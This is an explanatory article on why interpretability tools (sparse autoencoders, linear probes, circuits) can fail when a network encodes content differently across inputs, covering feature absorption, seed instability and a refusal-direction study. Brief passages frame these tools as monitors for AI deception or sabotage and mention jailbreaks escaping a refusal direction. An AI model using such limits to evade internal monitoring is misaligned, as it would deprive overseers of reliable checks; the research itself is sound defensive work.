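# Input-Dependent Representations in Neural Networks and the Limits of Feature-Based Interpretability

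## What feature-based interpretability assumes about how content is encoded

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer, so there is no written design that explains what each step is for. In feature-based interpretability, researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output and search them for content a person could name, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". One hope is that these internal readings might expose deception or sabotage that is not visible in the model's answers.

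Researchers fit feature-based interpretability tools on one set of inputs and then apply them to others. This works only if the network encodes the same content in the same way on the new inputs. When it doesn't, the tool's output doesn't show this, because the tool returns a number for every input, whether or not that number is meaningful.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the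 vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the current sum, does its computation and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Information that one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space rather than meaningful individual coordinates.

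An *activation*, written h, is the vector a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

### Content and vehicle

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction that philosophers of mind have long drawn between the *content* of a representation, which is what it is about, and its *vehicle*, which is the internal state that carries the content and affects the rest of the system.

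In written numbers, the vehicle (the symbol) and the content (the number it represents) can vary independently. "12" and "XII" both represent twelve, but "12" means ten in base eight. A reader who knows only ordinary decimal notation will not recognize "XII" as twelve, and will misread a base-eight "12" as twelve without noticing.

Here *feature* always means a piece of content that the network represents. Its *encoding format* is how activations represent that content: the direction or subspace used, how concentrated the representation is, and the layer and position where it occurs.

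### The linear representation hypothesis and the fixed code

Most of the field's tools rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the version of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, every feature has a direction W, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

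h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

If W₁ is the direction for French, a French sentence gives x₁ a large value and an English one gives it a value near zero. A space of a thousand dimensions can hold far more than a thousand nearly perpendicular directions, and features interfere little with one another when only a few are present at once. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage, Hume and their co-authors call *superposition*. They expect features to be encoded linearly because networks consist mostly of linear functions. A later layer can pick out a direction with a single dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

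*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. A substantial fraction of these papers rely on the hypothesis to justify their methods. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

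Even the weaker form covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates the claim that a content shifts activations by a constant offset, the claim that a linear formula can recover it, and the claim that activations are sums of feature directions. The offset and the formula's weights are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they can point in different directions. Suppose French text moves activations along one direction and formal text moves them along another, 45 degrees away. The weights of a formula that detects French and ignores formality must be at right angles to the formality direction, so they cannot point along the French one.

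In the sum above, only the strengths x vary with the input, while the directions W are fixed. The formalisation in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) likewise uses one vector per concept for all inputs. Both rely on a further assumption, the *fixed-code assumption*, that a given content is encoded in the same format on every input.

A feature can be linearly represented on each kind of input without having the same direction across all of them. Lee and colleagues propose calling a feature linearly represented at a given place in a model, on a given dataset, if some set of weights predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. A feature could meet that definition on newspaper text with one set of weights and on chat messages with an unrelated set. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, likewise notes that classes a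 linear classifier can separate need not have consistent directions. In an older example, adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors from 2014 solved 75% of the problems on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one.

There is some reason to expect a fixed code, because a layer applies the same weights to every input. If a piece of content should have the same effect everywhere, the simplest way to achieve that is to encode it in the same direction everywhere. But attention and MLP components respond to combinations of features, and a model with dozens of layers has room for separate mechanisms to handle the same content in prose and in program code. Training rewards correct predictions whether the model uses one format or two.

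### Three tools and what each holds constant

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. The units are its *latents*. For an activation h, the encoder computes the latent values z, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(E h + e)

ĥ = D z + d

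E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and d are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. ‖z‖₁ adds up the latent values, and λ sets how heavily that sum is penalised. Some versions penalise the number of active latents instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this kind of penalty on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. They trained on educational web pages and evaluated on held-out pages from the same collection, as is normal, so the reconstruction scores apply to text of that kind.

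Each latent has one row of E, which determines when it is active, and one column of D, which is the direction it contributes. Both are fixed after training. If the network encodes the same content along the opposite direction on some other inputs, ReLU sets the latent to zero, just as if the content were absent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that a standard ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others, and that autoencoders miss concepts whose geometry does not match the assumptions built into their encoder.

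**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property of the input. The usual kind is logistic. It turns an activation into a probability p that the property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·h + b))

Here a is a vector of weights, a·h is its dot product with the activation, and b is a constant. Each label y is 1 or 0, and training adjusts a and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which penalises confident errors heavily.

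Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for perfect ordering, 0.5 for chance, and 0 for a perfectly reversed ordering. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If every score in a new dataset is higher by the same large amount, accuracy can drop to 50% while AUROC stays at 1, and changing the threshold fixes this without changing the probe's direction. The probe assumes a fixed code because its direction, the vector a, is the same for every input.

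A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components or connections that is thought to carry out a particular task. One way to find a circuit is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run, and measures how far the output moves from Paris towards Rome. Components with large effects are candidates for the circuit.

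To check the result, the researcher *ablates* everything else, which means replacing the output of each remaining component with zero or with its average over a set of prompts. Let m be a measure of performance, for example the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The normalised *faithfulness* score is then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is performance with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty one 0 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 85%. It can exceed 100% when the ablated parts were working against the right answer.

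A circuit depends on the fixed code mainly by assuming that information stays in the same places. It lists the places that patching found to matter on the tested prompts. On other prompts, the same information may travel through other components. If it does, the circuit's faithfulness drops even though the model still answers correctly.

### Early warnings

Before SAEs became common, researchers had noticed that an interpretation based on one dataset could fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in Google's language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia opened with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four datasets, the annotated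 neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions looked meaningful about as often as neurons did (82% and 80%). Much of the apparent meaning therefore came from sentences that lay close together within each dataset rather than from anything a neuron detected.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem in small transformers that match brackets. They simplified each model by reducing the vectors that control attention to four dimensions, chosen using training data. The simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but deviated considerably on new ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Models trained on Java showed a similar gap on JavaScript, PHP and Go but not on Java code with deeper nesting, so new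 kinds of input do not always make a simplified model deviate from the original.

### Why a reading fails on new inputs

A *transfer test* exposes such failures by fitting a probe, latent or circuit on one input condition and measuring it, unchanged, on another. Inputs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they differ in source or kind from the fitting data. A bad result on OOD inputs has three possible explanations, each calling for a different response.

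The content itself may have changed. On the new inputs, the network may represent a different value of the property or not represent the property at all. For instance, when a factuality score reverses during a conversation, the model's representation of whether the claim is true may have reversed too. In such cases the tool's output is correct, so the tool does not need to be repaired.

Alternatively, the format may change, so that the network still represents the content with the same value, but along another direction, more diffusely, or at another layer or position. The fixed-code assumption then fails, but a tool fitted on the new inputs would work.

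Alternatively, the tool may have been flawed from the start. A probe may have learned a proxy, another property that correlated with the label in the fitting data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen3 model's activations to distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions. In the first version of the dataset, prompt length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Matching the lengths reduced that figure to 0.66, but a classifier given only which words occurred in each prompt still reached 0.991. The probe's perfect score on those 400 length-matched prompts could therefore reflect vocabulary. An SAE can similarly fail when its dictionary has no latent for the content, or when more specific latents activate in place of a general one on some inputs (feature absorption).

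### A toy example

A small calculation shows which measurements distinguish these explanations. Let s be the language of a text, +1 for French and −1 for English, with equal numbers of each. Let v and w be perpendicular vectors of length 1. In condition A, say newspaper text, the activation is s times v. A probe fitted there learns the direction v and classifies a text as French when the dot product of v with the activation is positive, which is correct for every text in condition A. In condition B, say chat messages, the activation takes one of three forms.

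| Activation in B | A-probe tested on B | Probe refitted on B | One probe fitted on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) −s times v | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| (2) s times w | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| (3) unrelated to s | 50% | 50% | – |

In B the sign is reversed, so the A-probe computes −s and is always wrong. Its 0% accuracy shows that the activations still carry all the information needed, since swapping the probe's two answers would make it always right. However, no linear probe can work in both conditions, because the activation v means French in A and English in B. Any classifier that gives one answer per activation gets half of the pooled examples wrong.

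With the perpendicular code, the A-probe computes zero for every input, so it always gives the same answer and is right half the time, as it would be if the content had vanished. Refitting the probe shows that the content is still present. A pooled probe also succeeds by using the direction v + w, whose dot product with the activation is s in both conditions. Good performance after training on varied data therefore does not establish that the code is fixed, because the probe may have combined the directions of several codes.

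Real directions seldom turn by exactly 90 or 180 degrees. Suppose the direction in B lies at an angle θ to v, and the activations have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The A-probe then scores about 98% at θ = 0, 84% at 60 degrees and 64% at 80 degrees, while a refitted probe scores 98% at every angle. Nabi reports a rotation of this sort between two versions of a model, rather than between two kinds of input. After a round of reinforcement learning, a refitted probe still reached an AUROC of 1.00, but its direction had a cosine of only about 0.45 with the old one (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). With 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions, many directions separate the groups, so two probes could differ by accident. The difference between the group averages doesn't depend on which of these directions a probe finds, and it turned by as much.

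A similar sign reversal is well known from a model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, whereas probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Black stones are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so the same code changes sign every turn if read as colour but stays fixed if read as ownership. Whether a code counts as fixed thus depends on which content one names, and the distinction between a change of format and a probe with the wrong label is less sharp than the list of explanations suggests. The bottom row of the table is also ambiguous, since it fits both a network that has stopped representing s and an A-probe that had tracked a proxy all along.

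### Why a successful refit does not show use

A refitted probe with high accuracy on held-out examples shows that someone with access to the activations can recover the content, but not that the model uses it. In the perpendicular code, for example, the only later layer that processes language might compute the dot product of its input with v. On condition B, that dot product is zero for both French and English, so the model's output does not depend on s, even though the refitted probe scores 100%.

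Information that no later layer needs can remain in the residual stream's sum, so a probe may decode information that the model does not use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore distinguish claims about what can be decoded from a layer from claims about what the layer computes, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. A probe that predicts refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the behaviour. Philosophers have raised the same objection to probes for truth. Williams and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a state which carries information about truth counts as a belief only if it drives appropriate behaviour.

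To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. In the toy example, that means replacing s times w with −s times w during a run on condition B and checking whether the model starts to treat French as English. If it does, the model uses the second format, which the old probe missed. If it does not, the refit has found information that is present but unused, at least for the behaviour measured. The intervention has the same limit as the tools. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it establishes an effect only under the conditions tested. For example, a direction that controls refusal on one set of prompts may not control it on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals.

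## First-letter features that fail on particular words

Spelling is a convenient test for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because a word's first letter is unambiguous, and language models can usually name it even though they receive most common words as whole tokens rather than as letters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that latents that seem to represent a first letter, such as "starts with S", are inactive on some words that start with that letter. These exceptions come from the SAE's training objective rather than from a change in how the network encodes letters.

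### The spelling experiments

Most of the work used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for it. These SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and differ in L0, the average number of latents active per token. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so the findings come from more than one model.

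Each prompt contains a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then an unsolved one ("dog has the first letter:"). The researchers trained linear probes on 80% of the words to predict the first letter from the activation at the word's token (here, "dog"), and tested both the probes and SAEs on the other 20%. For each letter, they picked the SAE latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Usually only one or two latents stood out.

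They compared latents and probes by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of words activating the latent that start with the letter) with recall (the share of words starting with the letter that activate the latent). No SAE matched the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision but missed many words, while those from SAEs with a high L0 caught more words but made more false detections. The best average scores came at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though the best L0 varied by letter.

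A case in layer 3 shows that low recall can have causes other than a slightly high activation threshold. Latent 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81 for "starts with S" and is active on most S-words, but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", is active instead. Its cosine similarity with the S-probe is just 0.12, about a fifth of 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

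To test whether this affects the answer, the researchers set single latents to zero and measured the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S-probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model identifies the first letter of "short" using the small part of the "short" latent that lies along the S direction.

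The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. This is what we would expect if other latents encode the first letter for some words.

### Splitting and absorption

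*Feature splitting* happens when one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Someone who looks only at the first will miss the capitals, but the two together cover both cases, and both are easy to interpret.

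They detect splitting with probes limited to k latents, and count a split when adding one latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. For N, a second latent made almost no difference.

In *feature absorption*, a latent for a broad feature stops activating on some inputs that have the feature, and more specific latents carry it there instead. These exceptions cannot be predicted from the broad latent's typical examples. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this developing in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent is active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent is inactive on "Lily" and "Sue",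 which now have their own latents.

The absorption measure of Chanin and colleagues allows for splitting first. They find all the latents among which a letter has split, then collect the words on which every one of these is inactive although the probe is right. For each such word, they estimate by ablation which latent matters most for the answer. The case counts as absorption if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is then

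absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly as having the letter

This measure undercounts absorption because it leaves out words on which several latents share the letter or the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the word itself have little effect. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. In a later comparison using a similar test, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40.

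Newer variants replace the ablation with a measure of how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, reports full absorption separately from an average that also includes partial losses. Full absorption means that the main latents are off and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the letter direction. Absorption rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

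### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Take two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for the word "lion". The activation for an ordinary L-word is L, and the activation for "lion" is L + lion, because "lion" always starts with L. An SAE with two latents can represent "lion" in several ways, all of them exact:

| Encoding of "lion" | L-latent | "lion" latent | L1 penalty | Reconstruction error |
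|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Half absorbed | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Fully absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the "lion" latent has the decoder direction (L + lion)/√2, which has length 1. Multiplying it by √2, or about 1.41, gives L + lion, so the L-latent isn't needed. The encoder can produce this pattern if the L-latent's encoder weights are L − lion, because their dot product is 1 with an ordinary L-word and 1 − 1 = 0 with "lion".

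Suppose that 20 of 100 L-tokens are "lion". The total penalty is 80 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120 with separate latents and 80 × 1 + 20 × 1.41 ≈ 108 with full absorption. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the dictionary with the lower penalty. With absorption, the L-latent is active on 80 of the 100 L-tokens, so its recall is 80%, while its precision remains 100%. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that, for a pair of features like this, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, provided the specific feature ever occurs.

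The argument depends on the hierarchy, because if the "lion" feature often occurred without L, a merged latent would wrongly add L each time. In a toy model with four perpendicular features, an SAE recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one feature could occur only alongside another. When the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general latent's value dropped to about 0.67 in the joint cases instead of to zero. Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active latents doesn't help, since absorption frees one of them to represent something else.

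In the lion example, the network's encoding is fixed by construction. Every L-token contains the L direction at strength 1, so a probe along that direction gives "lion" and "lamp" the same score, and only the latent depends on the word. The same seems to hold in Gemma, where a probe fitted on other words recognised held-out ones. A latent can therefore depend on the input when the network's encoding does not, so this failure is a flaw in the tool rather than a change in the network's format. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces the difficulty to the loss, in which only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the underlying model's behaviour.

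Absorption can also make a transfer test misleading. If a second collection of texts is about zoos, and 60 of its 100 L-tokens are "lion", the L-latent's recall falls from 80% to 40%. A probe fitted on the first collection and tested on the second would show that the network still encodes L the same way, but someone who saw only the latent might conclude that the network encodes L differently in writing about animals.

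### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains a single dictionary with a loss that sums the reconstruction errors when using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The smaller sets have room only for general features and must reconstruct the activations without the specific latents that come later.

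In the lion example, suppose the inner dictionary contains the L-latent but no "lion" latent. The inner reconstruction has a squared error of 2 if the L-latent is inactive on "lion", because it misses both components, and 1 if the L-latent is active. As long as the sparsity penalty is not too high, the total loss is now lower when the L-latent stays active on "lion".

The researchers tested Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B against standard designs trained on the same data, mainly BatchTopK, an SAE that fixes the average number of active latents (L0). At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and a first letter took one latent on average instead of three. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating a concept so that it could be deleted without damaging others. But they explained 70% of the variance in the activations rather than 72%, and training with five nested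 levels took about 50% longer.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features because a blend reduces the reconstruction error. They call this *hedging*. Suppose that a single latent has to serve all 100 L-tokens, including the 20 "lion" tokens. The direction with the smallest squared error is then tilted about 13 degrees from L towards "lion", with a "lion" component about 0.24 times as large as its L component. In a toy experiment with the same proportions, the researchers found a ratio of about a quarter. Such a latent responds too strongly to "lion", at about 1.2 compared with 0.97 on other L-words, rather than having a gap there.

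Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, and hedging gets worse as they shrink. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found hedging at every width they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. They improved Matryoshka SAEs by adjusting how much each nested level counts in the loss, but both problems remained.

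### Absorption in 2026

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that absorption did not fall systematically with more training data. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activations, and SAEs trained on the smaller amounts often scored better than the 500-million reference. This fits the derivation, in which absorption is the best solution to the training problem rather than a sign of incomplete training.

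Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for a related effect, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose that k related concepts are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, and that each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. The sparsity penalty here is λ for each active latent, whatever its value. Separate latents cost λk and leave no error. One shared latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

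λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two concepts and approaches 1 for many. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, word families with lower predicted thresholds tended to have dictionary directions that favoured the general concept over the specific ones. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers, on word families that the researchers had not used to choose the measure. They had preregistered a different measure, which scored one prompt at a time, but replaced it before this test because it mostly reflected family size.

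The formula doesn't cover the spelling case. A token is only one word, so k is 1, and a shared latent alone is never more efficient. In the spelling experiments, the specific latent remains and the general one is missing, the reverse of what the formula describes. Zhang and colleagues list the spelling case as a separate notion of absorption.

Exceptions may also have causes other than absorption. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in turn into the same short sentence and compared the latents active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the noun's latents to stay active and new ones to join them. But typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents became inactive, and the share rose as they added adjectives. The pattern was much the same in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption,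 so absorption is probably not the main cause.

Some of this loss may be correct. For example, a latent for "noun straight after an article" should turn off when an adjective comes between the two. The experiment also doesn't show that the network stopped representing "shovel". In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. In SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, some loss is unavoidable whenever new latents become active. The same problem occurs with longer texts.

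### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The comparisons so far have been between words within one dictionary, but a second dictionary trained on the same activations often contains different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

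Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first matched each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other. They did this twice, once to maximize the average cosine similarity of the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160m. With nine seeds on Pythia-160m, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in no other SAE.

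Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, yet its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent is a unit of the network. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the mismatch, because longer training and fewer active latents make absorption worse, but both increased the overlap between seeds.

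How consistently latents reappear across SAEs depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In SAEs with the older L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable at a similar L0, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Training on ten times more data than usual left about 8% of the latents unstable.

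The amount of training data affects reproducibility more than it affects absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. By Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, only 2% of the latents in an SAE trained on 5 million activations matched latents in the reference. With 50 million, 29% matched, although that SAE's reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's.

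### Are subspaces more reproducible than latents?

The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found were active less often than stable ones, and their descriptions more often referred to word fragments or punctuation. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But they were not just noise, because the unstable latents from one seed together covered much the same subspace as those from another.

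A synthetic test shows how this can happen. The researchers built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of a few directions can describe every point in a plane, so SAEs with different seeds find the same plane but represent it with different latents.

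The evidence is weaker in GPT-2, because the subspace has many more than two dimensions. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A subspace of that size contains a large part of almost any direction, so some agreement between seeds is expected. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore present the shared subspace as one mechanism behind unstable latents, without claiming that it explains all of them.

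A latent can have a stable direction and still be unreliable. The matching uses only decoder directions, and absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. The latents for "starts with L" in two SAEs could therefore have identical decoder directions, and count as a match, even if only one of them fires on "lion".

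## Refusal, harmful intent and answerability: sparse features tested on other datasets

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed can learn different latents. Changing the training text also changes the latents, but more predictably. An SAE represents content well if it was common in the training text, and may have no latent for content that was rare there, even if the network represents that content clearly.

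### Web text and chat logs

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, used the same settings and were trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million logged conversations with chatbots. The researchers put both kinds of text into the model's chat format and then tested each SAE on both.

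| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 100% means the replacement doesn't worsen the predictions, and 0% means it worsens them as much as setting the activation to zero. On unfamiliar text, each SAE used more latents and explained 6 or 7 percentage points less variance than the SAE trained on that text. On chats, though, the web-text SAE's loss recovered was only about one percentage point lower than that of the SAE trained on chats. Someone who saw only that figure would probably have considered the web-text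 SAE good enough for studying a chatbot.

A more specific test used the *refusal direction*. Earlier work had found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. It is the difference between two averages:

r = (average h on harmful instructions) − (average h on harmless instructions)

The researchers computed the direction r from 64 pairs of instructions. The SAE's version of this direction is the difference between the average reconstructions. The constant d cancels in the subtraction, and because the decoder is linear, the result is D times the difference in average latent values. Each latent contributes its decoder direction, multiplied by how much more active it is on harmful instructions. The researchers ranked the latents by the size of their difference in average value, kept the top k, and refitted their coefficients to match r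 as closely as possible.

A single latent from the chat SAE came closer to the refusal direction than 32 latents from the web-text SAE combined. The chat SAE's top two latents were active on the formatting markers at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The web-text SAE's top latent was also active on such markers, but often at the end of the assistant's reply. Its second latent was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including single words such as "bomb".

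The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on web text. For this purpose, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. But the study covered only one small model and trained one SAE per condition, so it doesn't show how much the random seed affected the results for individual latents.

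### Why rare content gets no latent

The researchers attribute this to the dictionary's limited number of latents and to harmful instructions being much rarer in web text than general mentions of harm. Suppose pattern A occurs once in 100,000 tokens of web text, and a latent for it would lower the squared error by 10 each time, or by 0.0001 per token on average. Pattern B occurs once in 1,000 tokens, and a latent for it would lower the error by 1 each time, or by 0.001 per token. If the SAE has room for only one more latent, training favours B, although A matters ten times as much where it occurs. In chat logs where A occurs once in 500 tokens, its average reduction rises to 0.02 per token, and training strongly favours A. The sparsity penalty doesn't help A in web text, because a latent that fires rarely adds less penalty per token but also reduces the error less, in the same proportion.

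A larger dictionary can represent rarer patterns, but increasing its size alone may be a slow way to cover them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites an SAE with 34 million latents that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests why extra latents might not go to rare content. In its toy example, activations lie on a circle, and SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide the circle into progressively shorter arcs, one per latent. If a common feature has a similar shape, an SAE can keep lowering its error by adding latents for that feature while rarer features still have none.

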